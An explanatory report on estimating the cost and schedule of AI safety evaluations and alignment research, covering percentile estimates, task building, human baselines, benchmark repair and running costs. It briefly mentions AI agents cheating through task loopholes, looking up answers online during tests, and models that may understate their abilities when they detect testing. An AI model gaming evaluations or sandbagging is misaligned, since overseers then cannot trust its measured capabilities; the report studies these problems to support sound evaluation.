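# Forecasting the cost and schedule of AI safety evaluation and alignment research

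## What does a cost and schedule forecast for AI safety work consist of?

A cost and schedule forecast for AI safety work is an estimate of how much labour and money a project will take, when it will finish, and how likely each figure is to hold. In these projects, teams either design and build evaluations of AI systems or carry out programmes of alignment research. Estimators in defence, construction and commercial software have made similar forecasts for decades, and most of the available methods come from their handbooks.

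An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It includes the tasks, the scoring, the software that runs the tasks and records the results, and human comparison data. Those data come largely from human baselines, which are timed attempts at a task by skilled people, used to measure how hard the task is. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded several such tests, uses "evaluation" in a similarly broad sense and keeps "benchmark" for a standardised set of tasks meant for repeated use. Someone who budgets only for writing the tasks has left out the baselines and the software.

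Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, similarly defines alignment in its glossary as the effort to ensure that AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". A research programme consists of researchers, computing time and open questions. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for alignment methods that still work when a system can tell that it is being tested, and for ways to verify human oversight once developers have handed part of it to other AI systems. The document's more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, hope that it will inform research funding. A funder who wants to act on it has to ask what the work would cost.

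Funders are the most obvious users of a forecast, since they must decide how large a grant to make. In a call for proposals on capability evaluations, with a deadline of 1 April 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, so there is no standard price for a project in this field. Applicants were to spend no more than an hour on the first form and two to six hours on a full proposal, then settle the final budget with the grant-maker later. The budget in a proposal was therefore a rough estimate.

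Government institutes have a different problem, because their deadlines depend on when developers release models. The British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, partly with tasks from outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Tests like these have to be ready before the model arrives. Developers also depend on them if they have made "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or improving security, once a system crosses a capability threshold. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If the evaluation meant to detect a threshold is a year late, the company doesn't know during that year whether its systems have crossed it.

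Outside evaluators get limited time and access to a developer's system, which Open Philanthropy says leads to rushed and uncertain results. Often the developer has already chosen the release date, so these evaluators need to forecast how much testing they can finish by then, rather than how long a given set of tests will take.

### Effort, cost and schedule

Effort is the working time a project takes, in person-hours, person-months or researcher-years. Cost is the money it takes, which is effort multiplied by rates of pay, plus the cost of computing and anything else the project has to buy. Schedule is the calendar time from start to delivery. People often confuse these, usually by dividing effort by the number of staff and calling the result a schedule.

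The example suite, an invented project with illustrative figures, shows the mistake. It is an evaluation of 40 tasks: ten that would take a skilled person 8 hours, ten that would take 16, ten that would take 40 and ten that would take 80. Two people make a baseline attempt at each task, at $50 an hour. Staff spend 80 hours building each task, at $100 an hour. The suite also needs 10,000 lines of supporting software, and the plan allows 12 months for the whole build.

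Take one of the 80-hour tasks. A staff member spends 80 hours building it, and then two baseliners work on it for 80 hours each (assuming that both need the full time). The effort is 240 person-hours. Leaving the shared software aside, the cost is

80 × $100 + 2 × 80 × $50 = $16,000,

half of it for people who build nothing.

The task will take ten weeks to prepare if the baseliners are professionals with other jobs who can spare ten hours a week. The staff member needs two weeks to build it at 40 hours a week, and the baseliners, who cannot start until it exists, then need eight weeks to make their attempts in parallel. Dividing the 240 hours among three people gives only two working weeks, because it ignores this order and the baseliners' limited availability. A second builder who halved the building time (an optimistic assumption) would save one week. Baseliners who could work full time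 would instead reduce the total to four weeks. Neither change would affect the cost.

### Why a forecast needs a probability

If the manager of the example suite tells a funder that such a task will cost $16,000, the funder can't tell whether this is the cost if everything goes well, the middle of the manager's expectations, or a figure that includes a margin for overruns. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, says in *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* that a single figure gives no information about its own uncertainty and is not enough for a good decision.

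The usual remedy is to attach a percentile to the estimate. A project has a 50% chance of costing no more than its P50 cost, and an 80% chance of costing no more than its P80 cost. P50 and P80 dates work the same way. P80 specifies a probability, and the gap between the P50 and P80 costs can be small or very large depending on the project. It does not mean "plus or minus 20%", as the Australian Department of Finance explains in *Defining P50 and P80*.

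In a worked example from GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, a programme had a point estimate of $2.47 billion. After analysts allowed for risk and uncertainty, P50 was $2.61 billion and P80 was $2.79 billion, and the point estimate had only about a 15% chance of being enough. Contingency is money or time held above the base estimate to cover risks. A manager who wanted 80% confidence here would need about $320 million of it, or 13% of the point estimate.

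A careful estimate can have such a poor chance of being met because estimators tend to use the most likely value for each part, and tasks can run over by more than they run under. A task planned at 80 staff hours might take 60 if all goes well, but 200 if the first version turns out to be unsolvable and the builder has to start again. GAO notes in *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* that the average cost usually lies above P50 because overruns are more probable. A funder who gives every project exactly its P50 should therefore expect to run short overall, even if half of the projects come in under budget.

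Because of the same lopsidedness, the US defence department's cost-assessment office, CAPE, tells analysts in its *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025) not to be reassured by a "most likely" figure unless they also know the range of possible outcomes.

Which percentile to use depends on who would have to pay for an overrun. Australian government bodies must use a P50 estimate when a building project first seeks approval and a P80 estimate at the second stage, while the Australian Department of Infrastructure, in *Guidance Note 3B*, asks for both P50 and P90. A small evaluation group with one contract and no reserves has good reason to want P80 or higher. Two cautions apply whichever it picks. A P80 cost and a P80 date do not together give an 80% chance of meeting both: if the two were independent, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. (Late projects tend to be expensive ones, which pushes the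 figure up, but it cannot pass 80%.)

An estimate labelled "P50" may also not be a true P50. The Australian Department of Finance points out that if first-stage estimates were true P50s, about half would fall as the project matures. Most rise, and the department puts this down to probable optimism or to risks that the estimators missed.

### Four ways to arrive at a figure

Minkiewicz (2025), in *Cost Estimation Guidance for AI Software Development Projects*, lists four standard methods.

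- Expert judgement means asking people who know similar work what the project will take, sometimes by the Delphi technique, which brings several experts towards a consensus. For AI projects, Minkiewicz would weigh each opinion by how much experience of such projects lies behind it.
- Analogy starts from the actual cost of a finished project and adjusts it for the differences. In an example from GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods*, an engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust cost $5.2 million, so one with 16,000 pounds should cost $6.9 million, provided that cost really does rise in proportion to thrust.
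- A bottom-up estimate divides the project into small pieces, prices each one and adds them up, as with the $16,000 task above. Anyone can check what it includes, but a piece that the estimator forgets goes in at a price of zero.
- A parametric estimate comes from a formula fitted to data on past projects, with size and other measured features as inputs (for software the best-known formula is COCOMO). GAO gives one for setting up a computing site, $82,800 plus $26,500 per workstation, and warns against using it for a site with 200 workstations, because the 11 data points behind it run only from 7 to 47.

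These methods can produce durations as well as costs. The list varies slightly between handbooks. CAPE's basic four include extrapolation from actual costs instead of expert judgement. Extrapolation uses what a project has spent so far to predict the rest. That would suit the example suite, since a team that has built ten tasks knows something about the other thirty that no outside expert does. The team would need to choose the ten carefully, though, because baseline costs for ten 8-hour tasks would be a poor guide to those for the 80-hour ones.

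Minkiewicz thinks that all of these methods work less well for AI projects. Comparable past projects are scarce, and their data go out of date quickly as models and tools change. The work is also experimental, so the list of pieces in a bottom-up estimate changes during the project. She advises combining methods and giving a range. She is writing about commercial and military software that contains AI, and she says her guidance is based on lessons from recent projects and common sense, and that quantitative data have yet to be collected. Her reasons seem to apply to safety evaluations too, but her paper doesn't measure to what extent.

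### Building and research

An estimate by any of these methods normally assumes that the project will produce what it set out to produce. That is a fair assumption for an evaluation, because the buyer can specify the product. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks, for example, asked for tasks that were relevant to a plausible route to catastrophe and probably hard enough to take world-class experts days or more. It also asked for a private test set and clear documentation of the experimental set-up. A reviewer can check a finished benchmark against that list, though some items call for judgement. The example suite is even easier to check, because someone can count the tasks after 12 months. Building all forty might cost double the estimate, but it could be done with a large enough budget.

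The same call invited work on verifiable auditing, which would let a developer prove claims about a model to outsiders without giving them direct access to it. Open Philanthropy wrote that "significant breakthroughs would be required" and listed the likely costs among the open questions. Nobody can specify a breakthrough in advance, and it may not be achievable with any amount of money.

A project's P80 is the budget that has an 80% chance of being enough. A building project has one because its chance of finishing within budget climbs towards 100% as the budget grows. In research, the chance of success may level off well below that. If there is only a 60% chance that an approach can work at all, no budget gives an 80% chance of success, so the project has no P80. Its spending can still be perfectly predictable. Five researchers employed for three years come to 15 researcher-years whatever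 they find, so a funder can know that figure in advance without knowing how much it would cost to get an answer.

Many projects combine building work with open research. For example, one of the priorities that Bengio and colleagues set out is to develop evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate what it can do. A team could specify and build the tasks, scoring and software for such an evaluation on time and still not know whether to believe the results, because that depends on an unsolved problem. GAO observes in *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* that advocates of a programme tend to underestimate the technical challenges of a new system. An estimator can easily do the same by listing an open research question as an ordinary task in a building plan. It would be better to price the two parts separately and tell the funder what the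 finished tasks would be worth if the research failed.

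## What does it cost to build an evaluation?

A bottom-up cost estimate for an evaluation has to include the tasks, baselines, scoring and software, as well as the work of deciding which danger to evaluate, bringing in subject experts, checking all of the work and fixing any faults. Few groups publish a full budget, but they do publish pay rates, prize pools, occasional grants and the number of tasks they had to fix. This is enough to see which parts are expensive and why.

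### Deciding what to test

A threat model describes how an AI system could cause serious harm and which steps along the way are hard. Writing one costs little because it is mostly reading and argument, but it determines most of the remaining cost of an evaluation. METR's *Introduction* to its guide for task authors includes the example of a system copying itself onto a new server, and a team can build a test for that on rented computers. A realistic test of whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a virus needs a laboratory and people to work in it.

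Cost also influences which threats evaluators choose to test for. In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, METR researcher David Rein explained why the organisation concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. METR's threat models depend on those skills, which are also easier to measure because a program can check whether code works but can't easily check whether a short story is good.

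The next step is to write a specification. Authors who followed METR's *Specification* page described the environment, the prompt, the steps to a solution, the time and money a human would need, and the scoring method. METR offered comments within a few days, before the author had spent much time on implementation. A design fault might take an hour to fix at that stage, but it may have wasted $8,000 if it is found after two baseliners have each spent 80 hours on the task at $50 an hour.

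### Tasks and the knowledge behind them

In September 2025, Rein still considered creating the tasks the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work. A team can write them from scratch or use existing work. Existing work is more realistic, but somebody has to find suitable examples and adapt them to the team's software.

Until November 2024, METR paid outside authors a published rate of $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete their task, or $2,400 for an 8-hour task and $24,000 for an 80-hour one. It paid out more than $100,000. At the standard rate, $100,000 buys about four 80-hour tasks. The bounty usually covered testing as well as writing, because most authors had to find a skilled outsider to try the task and share the bounty with them.

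Paying in proportion to task length implies that an 80-hour task takes ten times as much work to create as an 8-hour one. That probably overstates the difference, because an author who starts from a known solution doesn't have to spend 80 hours finding it, but a long task does have more parts that can break. The budget for the example suite is simplified in the opposite way, with 80 staff hours for every task regardless of length.

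Some evaluation tasks need authors who are scarce no matter how much they are paid. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

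Some evaluations require knowledge that developers have to buy, which can cost more than the rest of the budget. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one case in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Canal said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Five would cost $250,000 to $500,000. Each would stop being a useful test once the software's maker published a fix, because models could then look up the flaw. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet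 by itself.

### Human baselines

The cost of baselines is the length of the tasks multiplied by the number of attempts and the rate of pay. METR needs baselines to measure an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. They would cost about $126,000 at $50 an hour and $253,000 at $100. Rein could not recall the exact bill, but he put the baselines for HCAST, the largest group of tasks in that study, at tens of thousands of dollars at least and possibly the low hundreds of thousands, which is consistent with these estimates.

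In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour and calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000. The real figure could be much higher. METR's advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, and an earlier call for tasks, *Bounty*, assumed that a decent engineer earns $100 to $200 an hour. At $100 to $200 an hour, the same attempt would cost $16,000 to $32,000.

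Money may not be enough, either. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its suite, in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. The previous version had 14 tasks of that length, of which METR had timed 6. Estimates save a lot of money, but METR is using them for the tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest models, because those models already solve most of the suite.

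A budget also has to cover failed baseline attempts, because METR sets a task's length from successful attempts only. Kwa and colleagues drew 558 baselines from HCAST and a set of machine-learning research tasks, and 286 of them succeeded, so each usable time took roughly two attempts.

The choice of baseliners also affects the hours. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who normally maintained the code. A task author who budgets for baselines based on how long the task would take them could therefore underestimate the hours by a factor of five or more.

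A few prices are also available outside software. In March 2025, Good Ventures made a $37,000 grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to find out how a group of experts would do on its virology test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*). For mathematics, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* guaranteed participants $150 each for four and a half hours, or $33 an hour, with another $10,000 in prizes. The competition was cheap, but it didn't attract the teams of experts across many fields that Epoch had hoped for. According to Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, most teams were about half undergraduates, and participants came largely from the Boston area, which has few specialists in mathematical analysis.

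### Scoring and software

If a program can score the answers, most of the cost of scoring is in writing that program, whereas human scorers must be paid again for every new model.

Epoch AI assembled 68 unsolved math problems for AI systems to solve with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Another project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. It still wanted experts to review the translations, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem would not solve the original.

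First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had to judge ordinary written proofs. After the first round, team member Mohammed Abouzaid described how difficult it could be to check whether results were correct. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the team planned to hire mathematicians as anonymous reviewers for the second round, funded by grants and donations from AI companies.

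METR wrote its own evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023 and has since moved to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect is free, but METR had to check whether the move changed its results. It used both systems to run five models on the old tasks, then three models on the new suite. Two of the five models scored significantly higher on the old tasks under Vivaria, but the two systems gave very similar results on the new suite.

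The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, had a similar experience with a borrowed framework called Harbor. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS had to fix faults exposed by its first large runs, and then reproduced OpenAI's published result for one model to check its set-up. A team that plans to save money with free software should budget for this kind of work.

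### Checks and repair

METR's *Documentation* page calls quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing a task. First versions often have bugs, such as a missing file that makes the task impossible or a loophole that lets an AI system cheat. According to METR's *Quality Assurance* page, METR prefers to have a skilled person who did not write the task attempt it with the same resources the AI system will have, which takes as long as the task itself. METR accepted a shorter check for very long tasks, so the tasks with the most expensive errors may be checked least thoroughly. In the shorter check, the tester reads the instructions, looks around the environment and describes an approach, perhaps with hints to speed things up.

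Tasks often need repair even after they have passed a check. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long they take a human, and 13 both. In total, it removed or changed 68 of the original 170 tasks, or 40%. Most of these had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that AI systems could exploit.

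The 73 tasks METR added were existing HCAST tasks that had since passed its checks, so dividing the cost of the update by 73 would understate the price of a new task. The update made the measurements more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the estimates for individual models also changed, falling by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5, mainly because the tasks had changed and because results vary from run to run. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some were no longer available. A team that changes its tasks has to pay to retest old models or lose part of the comparison with them.

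Epoch had to make even larger repairs. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. A month earlier, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems, even though experts had written them. A full human review followed. Epoch does not give the cost of the repair, but if we assume a mathematician needs five hours to check a problem, checking all 350 would take 1,750 expert hours, not including corrections.

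OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects, gives a better idea of the labour involved. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five experienced engineers then reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour at $100 an hour, both illustrative figures, it would cost $143,000 just to find the faults. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

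The faults were mostly in the tests and instructions. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete solutions. Some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. According to OpenAI, part of the problem is that programmers had originally written the tests to check one particular change and had settled many details in conversation. Taking tasks from existing projects reduces the work of writing them, but some of the effort saved goes into repairing them.

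OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro after giving up on SWE-bench Verified, which was already a repaired version of an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests can be fixed, but OpenAI also says that the benchmark had increasingly leaked into training data, and problems that models have seen in training need replacing.

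These rates may overstate the problem for an average evaluation, because groups are more likely to audit a benchmark when they suspect something is wrong. Lee puts the share of faulty questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, at around 6.5%. Still, a budget with no money for repair is realistic only if the evaluation has no faults. Repair is easy to leave out because faults are hard to spot early. While models fail most tasks, a broken task looks like a hard one, and it stands out only when models have solved nearly all the others. By then, the grant that paid for building the evaluation may have run out.

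### Trials with human participants

Evaluations that measure how much an AI system helps a person need participants as well as tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus.

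Much of the organisation went into keeping the comparison fair. The two groups worked in separate spaces, in morning and afternoon shifts, on laptops that the study provided, and firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using chatbots. An independent statistician assigned people to groups. Among study staff, only the two coordinators who collected the samples knew which group each participant was in. A committee of three, who did not know the assignments, decided who had attended enough to count as completing the study. The study also had an ethics review, a biosafety committee and an advisory board, as well as the usual work of running a laboratory, with DNA sequencing results due within 24 hours.

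The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the trial along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the trial as one of the most comprehensive of its kind in duration and number of participants. Hong and colleagues don't give a total cost. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, but don't state the rate. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, before staff, equipment or materials.

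Most of the cost depended on the number of participants, which in turn depended on a forecast of how hard the tasks would be. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the three central tasks. They needed about 75 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. In the actual trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the chatbot group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 440 people per group by the usual formula for comparing two proportions, which is almost six times as many as took part.

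Problems are also harder to fix in a trial. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on from the first task because so few people were meeting it. After the sessions ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus to match what their own staff could achieve. Rerunning the trial would have taken another eight weeks, whereas a software team can fix a task and run it again the next day. The researchers suggest larger pilot studies, which would add to the upfront cost but might prevent a trial that is too small to answer its question.

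### Costing the example suite

The example suite needs no laboratory or purchased vulnerabilities, so a bottom-up estimate is simple. All figures in the estimate are illustrative. The 80 staff hours per task have to cover specification, writing, scoring and checking.

| Length of task | Tasks | Baseline hours | Baseline cost | Task work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 160 | $8,000 | $80,000 | $88,000 |
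| 16 hours | 10 | 320 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $96,000 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 800 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 80 hours | 10 | 1,600 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| All | 40 | 2,880 | $144,000 | $320,000 | $464,000 |

The task work comes to 3,200 hours. This total excludes the 10,000 lines of supporting software because they require a parametric estimate.

The 80-hour tasks are a quarter of the suite but account for 56% of the baseline cost. Paying for one attempt at each instead of two would save $40,000. Replacing both attempts with estimates, as METR did for most of its long tasks, would save $80,000 but leave the suite with no measured times for its hardest tasks. Adding ten tasks of 160 hours each would require another $160,000 for baselines, more than for all 40 original tasks. Rein expects baselines to become the dominant cost at some point, and adding longer tasks like these would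 make that happen.

Several of the plan's cost assumptions look too low given the evidence. At $100 an hour, the rate in METR's advertisement, the baselines would cost $288,000, nearly as much as the task work. If baseliners succeed about half the time, as they did for Kwa and colleagues, both attempts will fail on nine or ten of the 40 tasks. Timing two successful attempts per task would take almost four attempts on average. Even at $50 an hour, that would bring the baselines to about $281,000 if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. The plan also allows little staff time for checking. A full trial run of an 80-hour task would use up all of that task's staff time, so the first baseliner will in effect be the tester, and a serious fault will make that attempt unusable as a measurement.

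The plan includes no money for repairs. Suppose 30% of the tasks turn out to be broken, as in SWE-bench Pro. That would be 12 tasks, three of each length. If repairing each one takes half of its original staff time and two new baselines, the repairs would take 480 staff hours and 864 baseline hours. The staff time would cost $48,000 and the baselines $43,200, adding $91,200, or about a fifth, to the total.

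## What does it cost to run an evaluation?

A team builds an evaluation once, apart from repairs, but it pays to run it again for every new AI system. One round of testing costs

tasks × repeats × systems × settings × mean cost per attempt + grading + staff time to read the records.

Repeats are the number of times a system attempts each task. Settings are the different ways of running the same system, for example with more or less reasoning, or with different agent software. Agent software is the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model act over many steps, for example by browsing the web or running code. Most of the cost of an attempt is for the text that the model reads and writes. Developers charge for this text by the token, a unit about the size of a short word. Some attempts also need rented computers.

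Most of these terms multiply, so a plan can be expensive even if each number in it looks modest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 at list prices, or $1.84 each, although OpenAI gave the team free credit for its models. This excludes the cost of the staff who wrote the software. Spreading the work over hundreds of rented machines cut the running time from weeks to hours.

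The $40,000 covered a single run of each combination. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from a company that hosts AI models and data, calculates that running each combination eight times would bring the total to about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs.

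The number of systems to evaluate can also grow quickly if a developer tests a model during training. The Pythia project released 154 saved versions of each of 16 small models, or 2,464 in all, and testing them all could cost more than training the models did.

### Grading and reading

PaperBench tests whether AI systems can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. Running it once on one system costs about $9,500. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of tokens on each of the 20 papers, or $8,000 in total. Most of the rest pays for an AI judge. *PaperBench* (2025) puts the judge's cost at about $66 per paper with the small model o3-mini, or $1,320 for all 20. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the attempts. A variant that grades only the code, without running it, costs about $4,200 in total but is a weaker test.

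Human graders are slower and usually cost more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions in the second round of the First Proof mathematics project, with two or three referees for each submission. The round therefore required between 78 and 117 reviews to cover ten problems and four AI systems.

Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did, because a score can hide cheating or a broken test. As an illustration, if a person paid $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each of the 21,730 attempts in Kapoor and colleagues' study, the reading would take about 3,600 hours and cost $362,000, nine times as much as running the attempts. Kapoor and colleagues instead had an AI tool search the records from some of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found agents that had looked up the answers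 online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

They also found that the agent software supplied with one benchmark contained some of the test examples, which invalidated the results of runs they had already paid for. Reading the records of a small trial run first could have saved most of that money.

### Why costs vary so much

The cost of running the same benchmark varies enormously from one system and setting to another, as Hugging Face's figures show:

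| Benchmark | What one run includes | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming tasks | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

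Hugging Face attributes much of this to agent software, citing *General Agent Evaluation*, a $22,000 study in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold. The study combined five agents with three language models on six benchmarks, so some of the spread may come from the models.

Comparisons that hold the model constant show a smaller but still large effect. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)* page, running Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web cost $1,577 with a program called Browser-Use, which scored 40.0%, and $246 with one called SeeAct, which scored 36.7%. With GPT-5, Browser-Use cost $736 and SeeAct $171, but Browser-Use scored ten points lower. The choice of model affected cost more than the choice of software. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Browser Use* page lists costs on this benchmark from $8.83 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to $1,610 with Sonnet 4 at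 high reasoning.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that two systems differed ninefold in cost but only by about two percentage points in score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page shows that the more expensive system scored lower. It cost $1,577 and scored 40.0%, while the other cost $171 and scored 42.3%, a difference of seven tasks out of 300. Paying for more reasoning also left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

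An estimator can't assume that a model that is expensive on one benchmark will be expensive on another. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs from June 2026 for three models using the same agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest on Commit0, a programming benchmark, at $64, compared with $300 for GPT-5.5 and $674 for Claude 5. On SWE-bench Verified it was the most expensive, at $935, compared with $760 for GPT-5.5 and $715 for Claude 5.

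Forecasting tokens and prices separately is safer. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Opus cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4, and three Sonnet runs on the benchmark (two with Browser-Use and one with SeeAct) cost $3,433 in total. The same number of tokens would have cost about $17,000 at Opus prices, so their estimate looks reasonable if Opus would have used about as many tokens as Sonnet did.

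Past costs need checking before anyone uses them in a forecast. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated a leaderboard's costs from its token records. The typical published figure was right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted stored text twice. Others were five times the current cost because OpenAI had since cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks for AI agents, calculates all costs from a frozen price list so that a price cut doesn't look like an improvement in the agent.

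### Why last year's bill is a poor guide

The price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given in May 2025, put the fall at anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a smaller one, of about 5 to 10 times a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted

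log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time,

after transforming the scores to allow for their limits of 0% and 100%. The coefficient c measures how fast the cost changes for a fixed score. Their estimate is lower partly because they counted the cost of the whole run rather than the price per token. Newer models charge less per token but often use many more of them.

The uncertainty is greatest for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most resembles an agent evaluation. Its cost fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell by an estimated factor of 5.3 a year, with a narrower interval of 2.4 to 11.5.

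Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can hold. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times more than before. The rise is uncertain because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

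Suppose an evaluation of today's best model costs $4,000. If these trends continued, testing a model with the same score in a year would cost $400 to $800, while testing the new best model would cost $12,000 to $72,000. A safety institute usually needs to test the new best model. Individual models can go against the trend. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published computations, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 with a score of 77.8% for $87. The older Opus 4.1, run with different agent software, scored 51.1% for $412.

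Cottier estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time may cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting for prices to fall would save money, but he explains that it would defeat the purpose, because by the time the tests are cheap, the capability is also cheap and many more people can use it.

### Spending caps

Evaluators can make the cost predictable by limiting spending on each attempt. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath Erdős, its set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, allowing $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. A run can therefore cost at most 68 × $300, or $20,400. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the official run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, because Astra solved only two problems and used up its budget on the rest.

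Even a dollar cap is provisional when the model is not yet on sale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch recalculates the cost of each attempt once the developer publishes its prices, and counts a solution only if the recalculated cost is under $300.

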